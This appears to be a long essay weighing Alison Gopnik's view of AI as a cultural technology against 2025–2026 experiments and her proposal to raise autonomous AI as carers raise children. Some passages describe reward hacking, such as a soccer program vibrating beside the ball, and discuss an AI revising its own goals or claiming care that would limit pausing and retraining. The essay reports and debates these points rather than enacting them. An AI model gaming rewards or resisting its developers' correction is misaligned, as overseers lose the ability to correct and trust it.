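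In a second experiment with 296 people, GPT-4o again came close to human performance on the four-option problems. With nine options, people scored 79 per cent and GPT-4o scored 71, although this time GPT-4o was not told to assess each object in turn. In the first experiment, GPT-4o almost always failed one problem, which asked how to cut a cucumber into cubes without a kitchen knife. 80 per cent of people chose a ruler, but GPT-4o tended to choose a peeler. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that, without having handled such things, it may be hard to learn that a ruler will cut soft food. That would fit Gopnik's view well, but the evidence is one problem out of twenty.

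Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AFFORDANCE20Q*, made the task harder by hiding what the object was. The player sees eight possible uses, such as piercing something or conducting heat, and can ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions about the object's material, shape, size and surface. People identified the right use in 64 per cent of games. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 15 models, did so in 46 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in 36 per cent. After about the fifth question, the models' questions did little to narrow the possibilities.

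When Jiang and colleagues instead named the object and asked for its use in a single multiple-choice question, models scored between 55 and 76 per cent. The researchers take this as a sign that models can recall what a knife is for without reasoning from its sharp edge. But naming the object removed the need to ask good questions, so poor questioning may explain part of the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 date from 2025, so newer models may do better.

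### Experimenting on an unfamiliar machine

A better test of discovery uses something nobody has written about. Yiu and colleagues used a virtual version of the light-up blicket detector. Children could experiment freely, and even four-year-olds worked out which blocks turned it on. When the researchers described the children's tests in words to several language models, including ChatGPT, the models failed to work out what kind of rule the machine followed. However, some models cited earlier blicket papers as the source of their answers, so the machine was less new to them than to the children. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports a 2025 finding that language models could identify the rule when any one blicket was enough to turn on the machine, but not when it took a combination, the same bias that adults show.

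Gopnik and her colleagues have since run an experiment in which models choose their own tests. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a made-up word, "nexiom", for objects that turn on a machine. Two of the four objects are nexioms. Depending on the rule, the machine turns on when either nexiom is on it or only when both are. Participants test whatever combinations they like, then say which objects are nexioms and which rule applies.

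The four objects allow 16 possible sets of nexioms, so with two possible rules there are 32 hypotheses. A test that cuts the remaining hypotheses from N to M provides log₂(N/M) bits, so a test that halves them provides one bit. The second rule is harder to discover because under it a nexiom alone does nothing, just like an ordinary object.

| | Any nexiom works: fully correct | All nexioms needed: fully correct | Average tests when correct, all nexioms needed |
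|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 12.0 |

On the harder rule, GPT-5 was right more often than the adults and used slightly fewer tests. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that the best human participants did better than GPT-5, averaging 8.5 tests. But the researchers defined this group of only six people by their perfect answers, so the group's accuracy is not evidence of a human advantage. The three other models, from Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI, did worse than the average adult on this rule, so GPT-5's result does not extend to language models in general.

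The same experiment supports Gopnik's premise about acting on the world, at least for people. Some adults only watched another person's tests, and others proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's. On the harder rule, 69 per cent of those who ran their own tests identified the nexioms, compared with 45 per cent of the watchers and 12 per cent of the proposers. This also qualifies the earlier finding that preschoolers can beat undergraduates at such puzzles, because those undergraduates had only watched. The models did not consistently benefit from choosing their own tests.

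### Cowen's objections

When Cowen interviewed Gopnik in October 2025, he objected that the Science paper had not considered reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. He said these models could prove some theorems, and that AI produced a new, if often minor, scientific discovery almost every day. Gopnik replied that the web is full of worked solutions, so a model can learn the pattern of steps and repeat it in a new context, much as a pupil applies a formula for multiplication. She said she would be impressed if models designed experiments that revealed something nobody around them knew. Cowen answered that they already did so in biology, but Gopnik did not discuss the example.

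Cowen also said that the model would usually beat human economists at solving an economics problem he made up. Gopnik asked whether the model would have a new insight about economics or merely apply existing methods. Earlier, she had compared the models to a written legal code, which contains more law than any lawyer knows but isn't a lawyer. But a lawyer has to apply the code to each new case, and if a model solves a problem that Cowen has just made up, it has done some of that kind of work itself. Gopnik acknowledged that the question was open: "We'll see what the outcomes are."

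Her description of the training was also incomplete. Developers now train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, as the Chinese company DeepSeek described in its January 2025 report on R1. The reward depends on whether the answer is correct, not on whether it sounds human or pleases someone. Yiu and colleagues had themselves described some reinforcement learning systems as closer to truth-seeking than language models. The premise that models learn only to predict or please therefore no longer holds for mathematics and programming, although it remains more plausible for questions such as how to comfort a friend, where no program can check the answer.

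### Discoveries in 2026

There is now a clear case of a new result in mathematics. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point of a space to another point. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map can be reversed near any given point. The conjecture was that polynomial formulas would then reverse the whole map. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. One can check such a counterexample by calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), noted that this one was extremely quick to verify but that brute force was highly unlikely to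 have found it.

That counterexample was not in any library. A defender of Gopnik's view could reply that the model applied existing methods, but most mathematicians do that too. The case shows that a system learning from human writing can help find something no human knew. Since pure mathematics requires no experiments, the case leaves open whether a system can learn about the physical world without acting in it.

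Exploring unfamiliar digital settings is closer to what children do. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments without instructions, where players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment but the leading models scored under 1 per cent, much as Gopnik would have predicted. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and about 70 per cent in the standard one, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79. The adapted setup clearly helped, but even without it these models can now learn a good deal by acting in a setting they have not seen before.

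Gopnik's case is stronger for the physical world. She told Cowen that there was a "giant gap" between large models and robotics, where robots have to get new data from real objects, as two-year-olds do. She joked that ChatGPT was the French philosopher Jacques Derrida in practice, because it produces more and more text without quite making contact with anything outside it. The experiments with cucumbers and hidden objects do not settle this, because the models only read about the objects. But her challenge to Cowen was about designing experiments, which does not require handling objects. If a model planned an experiment, technicians carried it out and the result was new to everyone, the model would have met her challenge without being able to explore a kitchen as a toddler does.

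### Can a cultural technology be an agent?

GPT-5 met the simple definition of an agent while it was looking for nexioms, because it had a goal, ran tests and used the results to choose later ones. The intelligent agents that Farrell and colleagues describe can also "design novel goals". Neither test shows that a model can do this, since Samiei and colleagues gave GPT-5 its goal, and ARC-AGI-3's designers fixed what counts as winning, even though the player has to discover it.

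Still, a system can be both a "cultural technology" and an "agent". The first term mainly describes where a system's knowledge comes from and how people use it, and the second describes what the system does. A lawyer is an agent even though she learns most of the law from books. A large model may work much like a library when it answers a question about contract law, but the same model can act as an agent when someone gives it a goal and lets it run tests or use a computer.

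Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle seek the truth as people do, since human brains do it. In 2025, they thought all such systems were "very far" from human abilities, and that more data and computing power would not turn large models into intelligent agents. The first judgement no longer fits results in mathematics and unfamiliar games. The second is harder to assess because developers have also changed how they train the models and what they let the models do.

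## Raising an autonomous AI as carers raise children

As developers give AI systems more autonomy, they have to decide what goals the systems should have and how far the systems may change those goals. Gopnik thinks developers could learn from parents. Her comparison was originally about learning rather than safety. In "The Ultimate Learning Machines", a 2019 Wall Street Journal essay summarised by Wladawsky-Berger (2021), she asked what kinds of learning children could do that machines still could not, and likened closely supervised AI to over-managed children. She extended the comparison to values in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, a 2023 column for the Association for Psychological Science.

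People often want conflicting things, which makes it hard to solve the alignment problem in the obvious way, by having a machine work out what people want and help them get it. Gopnik wanted to write her column, but she had to turn off the internet to stop herself scrolling. A machine that learned her goals by watching her might have concluded that she preferred to scroll. She also thinks a truly intelligent system should notice when the world has changed and revise its goals, so "more intelligence may inevitably imply more autonomy". She fears that designers who try to prevent this will get robot Stepford wives, which suppress their own goals and persuade us that they are doing what we want.

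Parents have always faced both difficulties. They pass on their values to children who will live in a somewhat different world, and give them a protected place to try out new values. Gopnik concludes that studying how carers manage this might help with alignment even now. She thinks that if genuinely autonomous AI ever exists, people will also have to care for it and help it create its own goals, instead of only using it for theirs.

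Gopnik does not think the time has come to raise AIs as carers raise children. In a 2024 conversation with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in Belshaw's *How to Raise Your Artificial Intelligence*, she called caregiving "a really powerful metaphor" but said we were not "in the ballpark" of raising AIs as if they were human. According to the John Templeton Foundation, she told an audience member that a system would be more like a two-year-old if it explored the external world by itself and changed what it thought as a result. Her July 2026 essay, *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, presents a digital child as a third story about intelligence, alongside the golem and the stone soup.

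### Ted Chiang's digital children

Gopnik's main example of raising an AI is a novella, Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010). As Stinson recounts in *Raising an AI Teenager*, its characters raise digital beings called "digients" from birth to adolescence. The digients live in a virtual world but can play in the real one using a robot suit. Then people drift away from the virtual world, and the digients' code won't run on its replacement. Their carers look for a company to help, and one interested company plans to use digients as sexbots.

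A carer named Ana realises that a prospective customer wants something that "responds like a person, but isn't owed the same obligations". She thinks this is impossible, because the abilities the customer wants come from years of experience, and a being with that experience deserves some respect. She also thinks that common sense that takes a person twenty years to acquire will take a digient twenty years too. Large models have since learned a good deal of common sense much faster from people's written experience, so she was probably wrong about the twenty years, at least for the things people write down.

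In a podcast conversation with Gopnik that Kottke describes in *Raising Artificial Intelligences Like Children*, Chiang says it takes several hundred thousand hours of effort to make a person, and that employers benefit from this work without paying for it. Eighteen years contain about 158,000 hours, so he must be counting several adults for each child. If an AI did need a real upbringing, the company raising it would have to pay for those hours itself, although it could then copy the AI.

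The carers also have to decide when to let a digient make its own choices. Suppose a digient says it is willing to work for the sexbot company. A parent would refuse on behalf of a seven-year-old but could only advise a thirty-year-old, and there is no agreed age at which a digient becomes an adult. Stinson suggests that an AI with good parenting and enough social experience might be both able and entitled to make its own decisions.

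### What children bring with them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, objects in his 2008 essay *Detached Lever Fallacy* that raising a child relies heavily on what is already in the child. The title comes from a science fiction plot in which a captain pries a lever off the bridge of an alien ship that can pass through asteroids and takes it back to his own ship, which can then do the same. In reality, the lever would be useless without the machinery behind it. Yudkowsky thinks a kind upbringing is like that lever. It works on children because evolution has given them brains that respond to kindness in particular ways, whereas a kitten raised in the same loving home will never learn to keep a promise.

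Some of this machinery appears very early. *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (Christian, 2025) cites experiments in which eighteen-month-olds, without being asked, helped an adult who was reaching for a dropped object or trying to open a door with full hands. Gopnik's column also credits children with sophisticated abilities, such as understanding other minds, so she can hardly claim that children develop through care alone.

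She could reply that large models give an upbringing more to build on than the hand-written programs Yudkowsky had in mind, because they have learned from human writing how people respond to kindness and to reasons. But they have also learned how both grateful and resentful children behave, and only experiments can show which behavior a given kind of training brings out.

Understanding people is also different from caring about them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a powerful machine that eventually turns everything, including people, into paperclips because making them is its only goal. Stinson asks why a machine clever enough to manipulate us would fail to see that we don't want that many paperclips. It probably would see this, but it might not care, just as a con artist understands what his victims want and cheats them anyway. Parents try to turn a child's understanding into caring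 by asking the child to imagine being in someone else's place. Chiang told Crockett (2025), in *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, that we have no idea how to build a machine that could do this.

### Can designers withhold autonomy?

Intelligence does not automatically bring the kind of autonomy Gopnik describes, since a system can evidently be very flexible about how it pursues a goal while the goal itself stays fixed. A chess program can beat every human player, but its goal is always to win. In the nexiom experiment, GPT-5 planned its own tests to pursue a goal that the researchers had set.

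Her worry about fixed ends is reasonable, though. She credits the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths with the idea that social media has already produced a "paperclip apocalypse of attention", because its algorithms maximise engagement, and outrage is engaging. But the people who run the platforms could change that goal, so the example does not show that the algorithms should be free to change it themselves.

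The line between means and ends is less clear in long tasks. If an AI looks after a woman for ten years with the goal of keeping her well, it will have to keep reinterpreting "well" as she ages. Designers probably can't withhold all autonomy from such a system, but they can leave the final say to her or another person.

Whether they would be right to do so depends partly on whether the AI has interests. Chiang contrasts respect for a colleague, who has preferences, with a woodworker's care for a chisel. The chisel doesn't want to be sharp, so a woodworker who neglects it harms only himself. He thinks AI systems have no preferences and won't for the foreseeable future, and he warns that companies might benefit from making people believe otherwise. He thinks a chatbot saying it suffers is no better evidence of suffering than a printer producing a bumper sticker that reads "Baby don't hurt me".

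He is right about the words, since a model learns them from people who do suffer. His confidence about future systems is harder to justify, because there is no agreed test for whether things can go well or badly for a machine.

Chiang's fictional digients have experiences, so busy carers can't just switch them off. A dog might not mind being suspended while its owner travelled, but a child would draw conclusions about how much its parents valued it. This is a problem for Gopnik's proposal because developers control AI systems by pausing them, testing copies of them and retraining them when they misbehave. Most people would be horrified by a parent who rewrote a teenager's values overnight. If an AI had a child's claim to care, its developers would have to give up some of their best safety tools or find a strong justification for using them.

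### No child outgrows everyone

Gopnik says that letting new generations change their goals has, by and large, served the whole human community, "at least, so far". One reason is that children grow up among people roughly as powerful as themselves. If one child in a hundred becomes a dangerous adult, the other ninety-nine can restrain them. But an AI might become more capable than everyone around it. If a company raised one AI with the same one-in-a-hundred risk and ran a million copies, there would be a one-in-a-hundred chance that all million were dangerous. The company could raise many AIs separately, but it would lose most of the savings from copying.

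Gopnik told Conversations with Tyler that good care makes children turn out more varied. If so, it may do the same to AIs, which adds to the difficulty because people who work on alignment usually want less variety in an AI's values. Care would suit their purpose only if it reduced variation in cruelty while increasing variation in interests and ideas. Perhaps it does this for people, but the garden comparison gives no reason to expect it.

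Gopnik also rejects the assumption that an intelligent system will try to get as much power as it can. She told Mitchell that more intelligent animals tend to be more cooperative, with longer childhoods and more adults to look after the young. She thinks intelligent systems mostly try to keep things stable, and points out that even a brine shrimp isn't trying to get all the krill in the ocean. But cooperation benefited those animals as they evolved, and an AI's training may reward something else. Humans are very cooperative and have still wiped out many other species. Stinson notes that people work to protect gorillas, even though destroying their habitat for palm oil would make potato chips slightly cheaper. This is not very reassuring, because gorillas are still critically endangered.

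Chiang points out that even a good upbringing can fail. ExxonMobil's executives almost certainly learned as children to treat others as they would like to be treated. He thinks large corporations behave much worse than most of the people who work for them, and he doubts that better algorithms would fix this. He also asks who would buy an AI that ignored its instructions and did what was best for the world, and says ExxonMobil certainly wouldn't.

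A company would be an unusual parent. Gopnik describes carers as expecting nothing back from the person they look after, but a company that raises an AI will usually expect it to earn money.

Gopnik wants norms and laws for AI as well as a good upbringing. She told Mitchell that putting electricity in everybody's houses would have sounded terribly dangerous in 1880, since people knew it burned things down, and that it works only because of elaborate regulation. Societies similarly require even well-raised adults to obey the law.

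### How developers train models now

Christian thinks that training methods have moved towards a relationship of care. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies what earns a reward, and the program often finds a loophole. In the 1990s, two graduate students gave a soccer-playing program a small reward for taking possession of the ball, and it learned to vibrate its paddle beside the ball, which counted as taking possession many times a second. Parents have the same trouble. The economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, and found that she was forcing water into him. Christian adds that parents use such incentives as a short-term tactic, not as the foundation of care.

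Later methods require less of the designer. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program watches someone act and infers the goal, much as an apprentice would. A Stanford team used this method to teach a model helicopter stunts from expert pilots' demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two results. A simulated robot learned a backflip after a few hundred such choices, although nobody had defined a backflip or shown it one. Developers then applied the method to chatbots' answers.

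Since Gopnik's column, developers have tried something closer to explaining values to a child, though the comparison is not hers. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers instead trained a model on cases like those in the test, it did better on that test but not on separate audits.

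This resembles the difference between a child who understands why hitting hurts and one who has only learned not to hit his sister. It also partly answers Yudkowsky, since the advice training carried over to the models' own conduct without anyone programming each response. But the effect is unreliable. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

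Anthropic also chose the values it was teaching, so it was still following the carpenter's plan, even though it taught by explaining. OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. The October 2026 revision also asks for more judgement, but within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. Its foundation is faithfulness to human intent. A parent may set similar limits for a small child, but expects the grown child to be free to reject the parent's values. OpenAI has good reason to give its models less freedom than that, because the training works so unreliably.

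### When the AI is the carer

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, would give the AI the parent's role. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, August 2025) reported his call for AI with "maternal instincts". According to illuminem, he reasons that people will not be able to keep machines submissive once the machines are smarter than they are, and that the only example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby with its mother.

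A baby has limited control over its mother. It can get her out of bed at three in the morning, but she decides what it eats and where it lives. TechCentral.ie reports another objection from the philosopher Paul Thagard, who argues that maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have. This is Yudkowsky's argument applied to the parent. Designers would have to find another way to make a machine protect people reliably, though the objection doesn't prove that this is impossible.

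Babies also grow up, but people might never catch up with a more intelligent AI. A closer comparison may be the elderly father whose daughter has to choose between his health, his wishes and his autonomy. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, reads Christian's essay in much this way: people raise AI systems now, and the systems may look after people once AI becomes more capable than humans.

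An AI that only served people's wishes would go badly for some of them. Christian points out that a system that inferred a compulsive gambler's goals from his behaviour would help him gamble. Christian suggests several grounds on which a carer might refuse a request: the carer's own aims or the community's, the person's future interests, the person's higher aims, or an objective idea of what is good for them. These grounds can conflict. For example, a dying man has little future benefit to gain from giving up cigarettes, although they are still bad for his lungs.

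Christian also thinks true care has to help people look after one another and eventually manage without it. He takes a warning from Ray Bradbury's 1950 story "The Veldt", in which an automated house does everything for a family. When the father proposes turning it off for a while, his son is appalled that he might have to tie his own shoes.

Rousse builds on the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that humans could become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". He fears that, besides practical skills, people might lose the ability to care very much about anything. He treats this ability as a set of skills that need practice: noticing what matters, putting it into words, committing oneself without guarantees, and making and keeping promises with other people. Current AI systems, he says, mostly cater to people by giving them what they ask for. He wants designers to ask instead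 whether a system gives people more practice in these skills or takes the practice away.

Rousse offers no measurements of such a decline, and the same help can have opposite effects. He worries that people who let AI draft their letters and arguments will never turn a vague concern into a real commitment. That could well happen to someone who has a chatbot write his wedding vows. But a tenant fighting an eviction in her second language already knows what she cares about, and a good draft may allow her to act on it.

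An AI carer should also be compared with the care a child would otherwise get. In *What would parenting by AI look like?*, Downes (2026) discusses an Aeon essay in which Tom Wooldridge argues that people who imagine AI raising children should think of neglected children as well as happy ones. An AI companion may give a child whom adults have rarely noticed a real experience of being heard and remembered. Downes thinks critics of such companions should explain what they would do for these children instead. By Christian's standard, the companion would also have to leave the child more able to trust other people, and a company that earns money from each hour of conversation has little reason to aim for that.
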